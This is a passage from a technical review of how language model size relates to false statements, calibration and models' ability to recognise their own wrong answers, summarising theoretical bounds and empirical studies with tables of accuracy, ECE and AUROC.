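Only Qwen2.5 covers a wide range of sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the exponent ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so the figures for families with few sizes are imprecise. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, so the curve would fit them perfectly even if the law were false.

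The design rules out some easy ways to get a good score. Each subject appears in one true and one false statement, so a probe that recognised only which subjects were famous would have an AUROC of 0.5. The test statements also use different relations from the training statements, so a probe can't succeed by memorising the facts in its training set. For example, it might be trained on statements about birthplaces and record labels, then tested on statements about military service.

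Larger models also have more activations, so the probe has more inputs. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the probe needed far fewer labelled statements on larger models. Its error fell halfway from chance to its final level after about 8,200 statements on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and after 240 on the largest. A simpler probe that read a single layer also improved with model size.

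These results show that larger models' activations contain more information about which statements are true, but not that the models use it when they answer. Wu and Wei only read the activations. To test whether the models use this information, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the answers changed. Judging a finished statement is also easier than recalling an answer. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest probe error in its family, yet the chat version described the wrong subject in more than half of its attempts on KGHaluBench.

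The probe could also succeed by detecting plausibility rather than truth. In one test pair, one statement gives the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* as Hindi and the other as Korean, and the title alone makes Hindi the better guess. A larger model may be better at such guesses, so tests that hold plausibility fixed are also needed.

### Why false statements depend on discrimination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a base model's rate of false statements can't be much lower than twice its error rate at telling valid statements from false ones. Their proof uses the probabilities the model gives to statements, so it doesn't need a separate classifier.

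Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text follows a distribution p and contains no false statements. The model learns a distribution p̂, and its rate of false statements, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

Now use the model as a classifier. Show it a statement that is equally likely to come from the training distribution or to be a random member of E. Call the statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. If err_class is the error rate of this classifier, then

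err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of statements that the classifier labels as valid. Then δ is the difference between the probability of A under the model and its probability under the training distribution.

In the proof, half of the test statements are valid and half are false, so 2 × err_class is the share of valid statements that the classifier rejects plus the share of false ones that it accepts.

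1. Every false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model. The share of false statements it accepts is therefore no greater than the probability that the model produces one of them.
2. The share of valid statements that the classifier rejects is the probability outside A under the training distribution. By the definition of δ, this is at most δ more than the probability outside A under the model.
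3. The model's probability outside A comes from rejected false statements and rejected valid ones. Each of the valid ones has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.

Adding these up gives 2 × err_class ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

A version for questions replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of false ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so this term is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a well-calibrated model must give false birthdays at least 19% of the time.

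Training a base model tends to make δ small, because if A had too much or too little probability, rescaling it would improve the model's predictions of the training text. A small δ is a weaker condition than ordinary calibration because it concerns a single threshold. When δ is large, the bound allows fewer false statements. For example, a model that always responds "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its δ is large because it gives that response far more probability than the training text does. Post-training can increase δ in this way, so a model can make fewer false statements without getting better at telling true answers from false ones.

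For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and C options, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound without δ:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt.

Here opt is the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. With four options, the rate of wrong answers is at least 1.5 times opt.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier proved a special case for facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the model can only guess those.

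Kalai and colleagues extend this result to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". With N training examples, of which a share s are questions that appear only once with an answer, they show that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. For a billion examples about birthdays and s = 0.2, the bound is about 0.19 − δ. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

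This limit applies to models of any size, because none can learn an arbitrary fact that was missing from its training data. It doesn't conflict with the gains on rare facts that Smith and colleagues found. A larger model can retain more of its training data, including facts that appeared only a few times, but it needs more data to learn facts that never appeared.

The main inequality counts against Claim A. If δ and |V|/|E| are small, a base model that makes few false statements must also have a low classification error, so it can't achieve a low rate merely by making false statements sound better.

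The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 0.4 and one wrong date 0.6. The classifier accepts the right date and rejects 363 of the 364 wrong ones, so its error rate is only 0.14%, but the model gives a false answer 60% of the time. The random false statements in the classification test rarely include the wrong answer the model is most likely to give, such as "Sydney", so a model can do well on that test and still give that answer.

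## Does calibration improve as models grow?

Larger models are more accurate, which contradicts Claim C, that scaling improves only the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The improvement in calibration that the claim predicts is also doubtful, because small base models are often already well calibrated.

### Why a base model should be calibrated

A base model learns by lowering its log loss, the logarithmic score of its predictions on the training text. Training should already have made any simple adjustment that would lower this loss, which is also why δ tends to be small in the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues apply this argument to whole answers rather than single words.

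An answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing, and take the total for the most probable meaning as the model's confidence. Suppose this confidence is c on some group of questions, and the top answer is right on a fraction a of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by a factor f, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The average log loss changes by

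ln(1 − c + cf) − a ln f.

Suppose a model gives confidence c to answers that are correct a fraction a of the time, and its odds are multiplied by a factor f. The slope of the expected logarithmic loss at f = 1 is c − a, and some value of f lowers the loss exactly when c and a differ. For example, if confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, a factor of about 0.64 reduces the confidence to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question, which is the calibration term of the logarithmic score. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss at any confidence level.

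That result is a theorem, but the rest of the argument is partly conjecture, because it assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn and that this one is easy. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probability of its first token, before the wording is settled. It can do this only if it can predict how likely it is to end up answering "Paris", though it doesn't need to predict whether that answer is right.

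Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, can break calibration because it no longer minimises log loss.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, can break it too, because the model often can't predict its answer until the working is finished.

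The argument also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. If most texts repeat a false belief, a model that matches those texts will be confident in the wrong answer.

### Agreement among sampled answers

To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four developers. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct. For each question they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1. On the factual questions, they used another language model to group responses that meant the same thing. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the answer as right if that group matched the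 reference answer.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Whether they answered in a word or a full sentence made little difference. A small model can be well calibrated on SimpleQA while getting almost every question wrong, as long as its 50 responses to each question rarely agree.

Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, since most developers don't publish their training details. Among these base models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Accuracy varied greatly across the models but calibration hardly did, which is close to the reverse of Claim C.

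Chain-of-thought reasoning made calibration much worse on the maths problems. On OpenMathInstruct, Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors (smoothed ECE) of 0.017 to 0.031 when they answered directly, and 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned first. Reasoning made the base models underconfident. For example, on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 responses disagreed with it. The underconfidence depends partly on which answer is scored. If the most common answer is always right and 60% of responses give it, a confidence of 0.6 is too low for that answer but matches the accuracy of a single response drawn at random.

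Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory further by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Calibration was good where the add-ons learned this easily and poor where they didn't. Most of the poor cases involved chain-of-thought reasoning, but one was the smallest model answering in full sentences, so size may matter a little at the bottom of the range.

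### How much loss can recalibration remove?

We can use the loss argument to test calibration more directly. If a base model is miscalibrated, someone who sees only its probabilities should be able to correct them and lower its log loss. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried this in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* on 45 base models with 7 million to 73 billion parameters. The models predicted the next token of web text from August 2026, so the test covers far more than facts.

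They fitted a recalibration map on some of the texts and measured how much it reduced log loss on the rest. The map may leave some miscalibration in place, so the reduction is only a lower bound on the calibration term.

A recalibration map with two parameters, which adjusted the probability of the top token, never lowered the loss by more than 0.044%. More flexible maps, which could adjust the probability of every token, lowered it by less than 0.34%. By comparison, average loss in the Pythia family fell from 0.915 per byte for models with 14 million parameters to 0.588 for those with 405 million. The best recalibration of the 14-million-parameter model lowered its loss by only 0.0015. All the models predicted the same text, so the fall across model sizes must come from better resolution or better calibration. Unless the maps missed a great deal of miscalibration, nearly all of the fall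 came from better resolution.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that ECE for the top token was between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points for every Pythia and Qwen model they tested. It fell by 0.76 points (95% interval 0.40 to 0.95) from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 72-billion-parameter one, so calibration improved with size there, although the smaller model's error was already low.

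### Long passages

Base models are much worse calibrated when they write at length. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the average entropy of the text a model generates, which measures its uncertainty about its own next token, with its average log loss on text that people wrote. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, meaning that its uncertainty matches its actual errors.

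Base models from four families received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy started close to the log loss and then climbed. A model trained on human text has to continue from its own text, and each odd choice makes the next one more likely.

Larger models barely improved on this in prose. The calibration error was roughly proportional to a power of model size:

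| Model families | Exponent for prose | Exponent for code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

Cao and colleagues explain the slow progress with a simplified model in which a generator goes wrong whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token after m training examples is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For the stories, α is 1.11 and the predicted exponent is −0.10, so cutting the error to a tenth would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. For code, α is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, so it would take a thousand times as much. Three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, and the developers of most of these models haven't published their training data.

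These results are compatible with those on short answers. Errors can hardly build up in a one-word answer, and in the next-token test every prediction followed text written by a person, not the model's own output.

### What post-training changes

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a well-known early example. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities for the answer options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after post-training, yet the two versions were about equally accurate on average across the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested. Post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

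The form of the reward explains why this can happen. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if the model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, then answering A a fraction s of the time and B otherwise earns 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s on average, so the best policy is to answer A every time. All 50 sampled responses would then agree, and the model's confidence would be 1 while its success rate was 0.6.

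Comparisons between training methods fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained to minimise log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, and was badly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Fine-tuning on examples gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse.

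*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters through the stages of post-training. By the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the model made 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base model. Raising the model's confidence in every answer, right or wrong, would also increase that count, so the increase is evidence of overconfidence but not of worse discrimination.

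*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews work reporting that some reward models, which score responses during training, also favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. But rewarding correctness alone can be enough to increase overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems raised its accuracy, but also raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to the responses available before this training. These already gave the model's final decision a high probability, so the training had no responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

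Reinforcement learning doesn't always make ECE worse. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), rewarding correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, raised accuracy on it by 32% relative to the base models and reduced ECE by 5%. On three other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose by 9%. Perhaps confidence rose on all four datasets but accuracy kept up only on HotpotQA.

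### Stated confidence

Calibration appears to improve most with size in post-trained models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven of these models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The two tests were ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The right option always came first in the TruthfulQA file, so Shen shuffled the options before testing.

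| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
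| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

ECE on ARC was 0.497 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.023 for the largest, a 95% drop. Shen attributes this to accuracy that "climbs toward a fixed confidence level". The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, so accuracy caught up with confidence because the larger models were right more often, not because they hedged more. The same arithmetic applies to the imaginary model that always gave 0.9.

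The table supports this reading. When a model is overconfident throughout, accuracy plus ECE is a good estimate of its average confidence. On ARC, the sums for the five Qwen2.5 models are 0.83, 0.88, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.94, a far narrower range than their accuracies. The one increase in ECE also fits this reading. ECE rose slightly between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, apparently because stated confidence rose by more than the 8.5-point gain in accuracy.

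The same model, Qwen2.5 7B, has an ECE of 0.043 on ARC and 0.211 on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy plus ECE is nearly the same on both, 0.92 and 0.90, so it seems to have stated about the same confidence but got fewer TruthfulQA questions right. Gemma 3 12B comes closest to the imaginary model. Its ECE on ARC is a tenth of the 1-billion-parameter version's, but its AUROC is 0.509, so its stated confidence did almost nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

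Smaller models can also be well calibrated if their confidence scores are corrected. Shen fitted Platt scaling to 200 questions for each model and test. On ARC, this cut the ECE of the smallest Qwen2.5 model from 0.497 to 0.022, about the same as the largest model's ECE without correction. The small model still answered only a third of the questions correctly, and its AUROC remained 0.522.

Shen's study covers only multiple-choice questions and models up to 14 billion parameters, but a similar pattern may explain an earlier result. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. GPT-4 was also more accurate, so the comparison doesn't show that the way it assigned confidence had improved.

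*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removes the effect of accuracy by keeping only the questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that three models all got right or all got wrong. On these questions, larger models had worse Brier scores. This would be expected if larger models are more confident in the mistakes that remain. But the result is weak evidence that calibration generally gets worse with size, because it comes from only three models and the questions were chosen by whether those models answered them correctly.

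### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found larger models to be better calibrated, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort out such conflicts by asking what is being calibrated and what it should match. It describes models that can correctly state that a coin lands heads 70% of the time but don't produce heads 70% of the time when asked to simulate it, so the probability a model states can differ from the frequency in its samples.

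| Study | Training stage | Confidence signal | What it should match | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base, answering directly | Agreement among 50 responses | Whether the most common answer is right | Low error at every size |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Base | Probability of the next token | The actual next token | Very low error, slightly lower in larger Qwen2.5 models |
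| Cao and colleagues | Base | Entropy of generated text | Log loss on human text | Very slow improvement in prose, faster in code |
| Shen | Post-trained | Stated number | Whether the answer is right | Error falls as accuracy rises |

The signal and the training stage both differ between the first row and the last, so these two studies alone can't show which matters more. Nakkiran and colleagues also applied their agreement measure to post-trained models, many of which were overconfident. A model whose responses always agree has a calibration error of 1 − a, where a is its accuracy, and this is the maximum for an overconfident model. The maximum falls as accuracy rises, but apart from that they saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error. Under either signal, post-trained models can therefore look better calibrated as they grow because their rising accuracy lowers the maximum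 error.

Where calibration improved substantially on questions with checkable answers, in Shen's post-trained models, it did so because accuracy rose, which Claim C doesn't allow.

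## Do larger models know better which of their own answers are wrong?

Claim B is that larger models are no better at recognising their own errors, so the AUROC for a model's own answers should stay flat as models grow. Unlike Claims A and C, it allows for rising accuracy.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and filling in the last word of a passage. They measured confidence as P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

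In almost every case, larger models judged their own answers better. Answers with a P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. Showing a model five of its own answers to a short question before asking about one of them also helped.

The Brier score didn't show all of this improvement. On the programming tasks, it didn't fall as the models got larger, because the small models got nearly everything wrong and could score well by calling every answer false.

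Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the model's probability of answering it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, counted how many were right, and fine-tuned the model to predict that share. The 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on the missing-word task. AUROC on these unfamiliar tasks generally rose with model size.

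A model could predict which of its answers are wrong fairly well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data, using the TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's P(IK) therefore reflected some of its own knowledge, but the difference was only about six points. A predictor built from B also forecast A's successes as well as one built from A, with an AUROC of 0.863 in both cases.

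### Size comparisons in newer model families

In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured a model's confidence in an answer as the average log-probability of the answer's words. They tested six post-trained models on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. A separate model graded the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Reduction in area under the risk–coverage curve |
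|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29% | 0.778 | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 0.821 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 0.858 | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24% | 0.755 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34% | 0.778 | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 0.725 | 26% |

AUROC rose steadily with model size in the Llama family but not in Qwen3. With 700 questions, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.01 to 0.02, so the rise from Llama 1B to 8B is too large to be chance, while the fall from Qwen3 4B to 8B is borderline.

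The Llama result contradicts Claim B if any rise in AUROC counts as better recognition of errors. It is weaker evidence that the models became better at judging answers to questions of a given difficulty, since AUROC can also rise just because more questions become easy for a model, which could have happened here. When Asaria and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects, Llama 8B got 89% wrong in its worst quarter and 32% wrong in its best. Across those two quarters, a confidence score based only on which quarter a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.80.

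The last column of the table improves with size in both families, but it also depends on accuracy. Even a perfect ranking of the answers could cut the area by only 45% at Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy, compared with 63% at Qwen3 8B's. The 8B model can therefore have both the lowest AUROC and the largest reduction of the three.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, and had each model give a short explanation, an answer and a confidence. They found that larger models were generally better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but that the gains levelled off. The Qwen3 family shows how much the size trend in AUROC depends on the signal:

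| Model | Accuracy | Agreement among samples | Stated number | Response probability | Hedging language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.628 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40% | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 0.768 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 0.817 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 |

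Agreement among samples became better at identifying wrong answers with almost every increase in model size. Stated confidence improved up to 8 billion parameters and then got slightly worse. Response probability got worse at 8 billion parameters but recovered at 14 billion, a recovery that a study stopping at 8 billion would miss. Asaria and colleagues found the same drop at 8 billion on different questions, which suggests a peculiarity of that model rather than sampling noise.

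Hedging language, such as "probably" or "might", was a weaker sign of a wrong answer in larger models. Tao and colleagues had another model rate how confident each response sounded. They explain that small models often ignored the required format, which the rating model treated as low confidence, and that many of those answers were wrong. The high AUROC for the smallest models therefore partly measures how well they followed instructions.

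In two other families, the AUROC of stated confidence rose with each increase in model size, from 0.513 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.718 for Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.599 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.712 for Llama 3.1 405B. Shen's results for stated confidence were much weaker.

The study is an imperfect test of factual recall for two reasons. Tao and colleagues discarded responses they couldn't parse, 17% on average and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3 0.6B, so the models' scores cover different questions. They also found that AUROC, measured from hedging language, was over 10% higher in subjects such as maths and physics than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, so the scores may be too high for questions that only require remembering a fact.

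*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on models' ability to monitor themselves. It reports that larger models generally do better, but that the evidence comes from few data points, mostly models under 9 billion parameters or proprietary ones of unknown size. In one exception it cites, the smallest reasoning models in some families were the best at judging their own answers on digit-manipulation tasks.

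### Models of the same size can differ as much

Cacioli studied four models of nearly the same size: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was again the average log-probability of the answer.

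These are the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1, after a correction to the grading:

| Model | Accuracy | Information about correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B post-trained | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes (third column) varies by a factor of 1.98. The AUROCs span 0.087, slightly more than the 0.080 difference that Asaria and colleagues found between Llama 1B and 8B. Models of the same size can therefore differ by as much as the gain from an eightfold increase in parameters.

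These differences matter when a model is meant to withhold doubtful answers. If the Llama base model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its accuracy would rise by 26 points, to 74.0%. Gemma's would rise by 17 points, to 80.1%. This gain followed the information measure exactly across the four models. For all four, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 affected accuracy but hardly changed the information measure, except for the Llama base model.

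Cacioli first tried to use the ratio meta-d′/d′, but an open question doesn't offer the two alternatives that d′ compares. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives means that d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model's ability. Small deviations from 1 reflect the shapes of the confidence distributions.

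Earlier versions of the paper also reported that the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence helped identify its errors, with a rank correlation of −1. This would have been worse news than Claim B, since it suggested that models lose the ability to spot errors as they learn more.

The pattern came largely from the grader missing right answers inside longer sentences, which affected Mistral most because its answers tended to be long. People who checked 1,200 responses found that the grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. If confidence also differed between long and short responses, its apparent ability to predict errors would have come partly from its link to length.

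The third version accepts a response if it contains an accepted answer as consecutive words. The rank correlation between accuracy and information is then −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. With only four models, a random ordering would give −0.80 or lower one time in six, so accuracy doesn't reliably predict how informative confidence is. In a further check of 630 responses, 18.4% of those the new grader rejected were actually correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

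Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, compared two models of exactly the same size but different generations. They asked each model TriviaQA questions and, in a separate conversation for each question, whether it knew the answer. They calculated d′ from how often the model claimed to know when its answer was right and when it was wrong. The two middle columns below are derived from their published figures.

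| Model | Accuracy | Claims to know, when right | Claims to know, when wrong | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 | 0.601 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 | 0.676 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69% | 44% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.713 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 47% | 79% | 73% | 0.21 | 0.649 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 | not reported |
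| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 | not reported |

Size alone doesn't determine how well a model's claims about what it knows match its answers. Qwen1.5 14B has a d′ of 0.21, hardly more than the newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 14B has a d′ of 0.90.

But the yes-or-no replies exaggerate the gap between the two generations. Park and colleagues also calculated AUROC from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and got 0.649 for the older model and 0.713 for the newer one. Their d′ values would imply AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.74 if the evidence followed two equally wide bell curves, as the theory behind d′ assumes. The older model's probabilities therefore contained more information than its replies, since it claimed to know most answers whether or not it did. The size trend within Qwen2.5 is also less regular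 in AUROC than in d′, because AUROC dips at 3 billion parameters.

The proprietary models are much more accurate than Qwen2.5 14B but have a similar or lower d′. Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong. This pattern fits Claim B, which predicts that larger models recall many more facts but recognise their own errors about as well as smaller models do. But the models compared here differ in much more than size, and the proprietary models' errors may also have been harder to recognise.

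### Are the remaining errors harder to recognise?

As a model improves, it probably corrects its lowest-confidence errors first. The remaining errors would be those with the highest confidence, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. AUROC could then stay flat or fall even if the model judged each answer as well as before.

Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and gives each correct answer a confidence of 0.9. It gives 40 of its wrong answers a confidence of 0.3 and the other 20 a confidence of 0.9, so its AUROC is 0.83. A larger model differs only in that it correctly answers 30 of the questions on which the small model had low confidence, and gives those answers a confidence of 0.9. Its accuracy is higher, at 70%, but its AUROC is only 0.67 because 20 of its 30 errors have the same confidence as its correct answers.

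Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every size. All the judges were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Larger models were also better judges. When each model judged its own answers, AUROC still rose with size, so the improvement in judgement outweighed the added difficulty of judging a larger model's answers.

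Small models' answers might be easier to judge for other reasons. Some of their errors may be obvious. Their right answers may also come mostly from easy questions, so a judge could do well by recognising which questions are easy. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from the idea that larger models make more convincing errors.

Cacioli had suggested that harder errors might explain the inverse relation between accuracy and information, but little of that relation remained after the grading was corrected. In Tao and colleagues' study, Phi-4-reasoning fit this explanation, with an accuracy of 91.5% and an AUROC of only 0.578 for stated confidence. But DeepSeek's reasoning model had an accuracy of 84.6% and an AUROC of 0.776, so high accuracy doesn't always bring poor discrimination. Some reasoning models also ran out of space before answering, and discarding those responses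 may have inflated their accuracy.

A better test would use models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way. Each model would answer the same questions several times, and every model would then rate all the models' answers. Comparing judges on the same answers would show whether larger models judge better. Comparing one judge's ratings of different models' answers would show whether larger models' errors are harder to recognise. Both comparisons should pair right and wrong answers to the same question, so that a judge can't score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

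A simpler test needs only two models' confidences and grades on the same questions. It divides the questions the small model got wrong into those the larger model gets right and those it also gets wrong. If larger models correct the most convincing errors last, the small model should have been more confident on the questions both models get wrong. If it was equally confident in both groups, this explanation would be much less plausible.

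Either test would need many questions, because accurate models make few errors. On 1,000 questions, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015 for a model that is right half the time and 0.03 for one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate model would have to answer about 3,500 questions for its AUROC to be measured as precisely.

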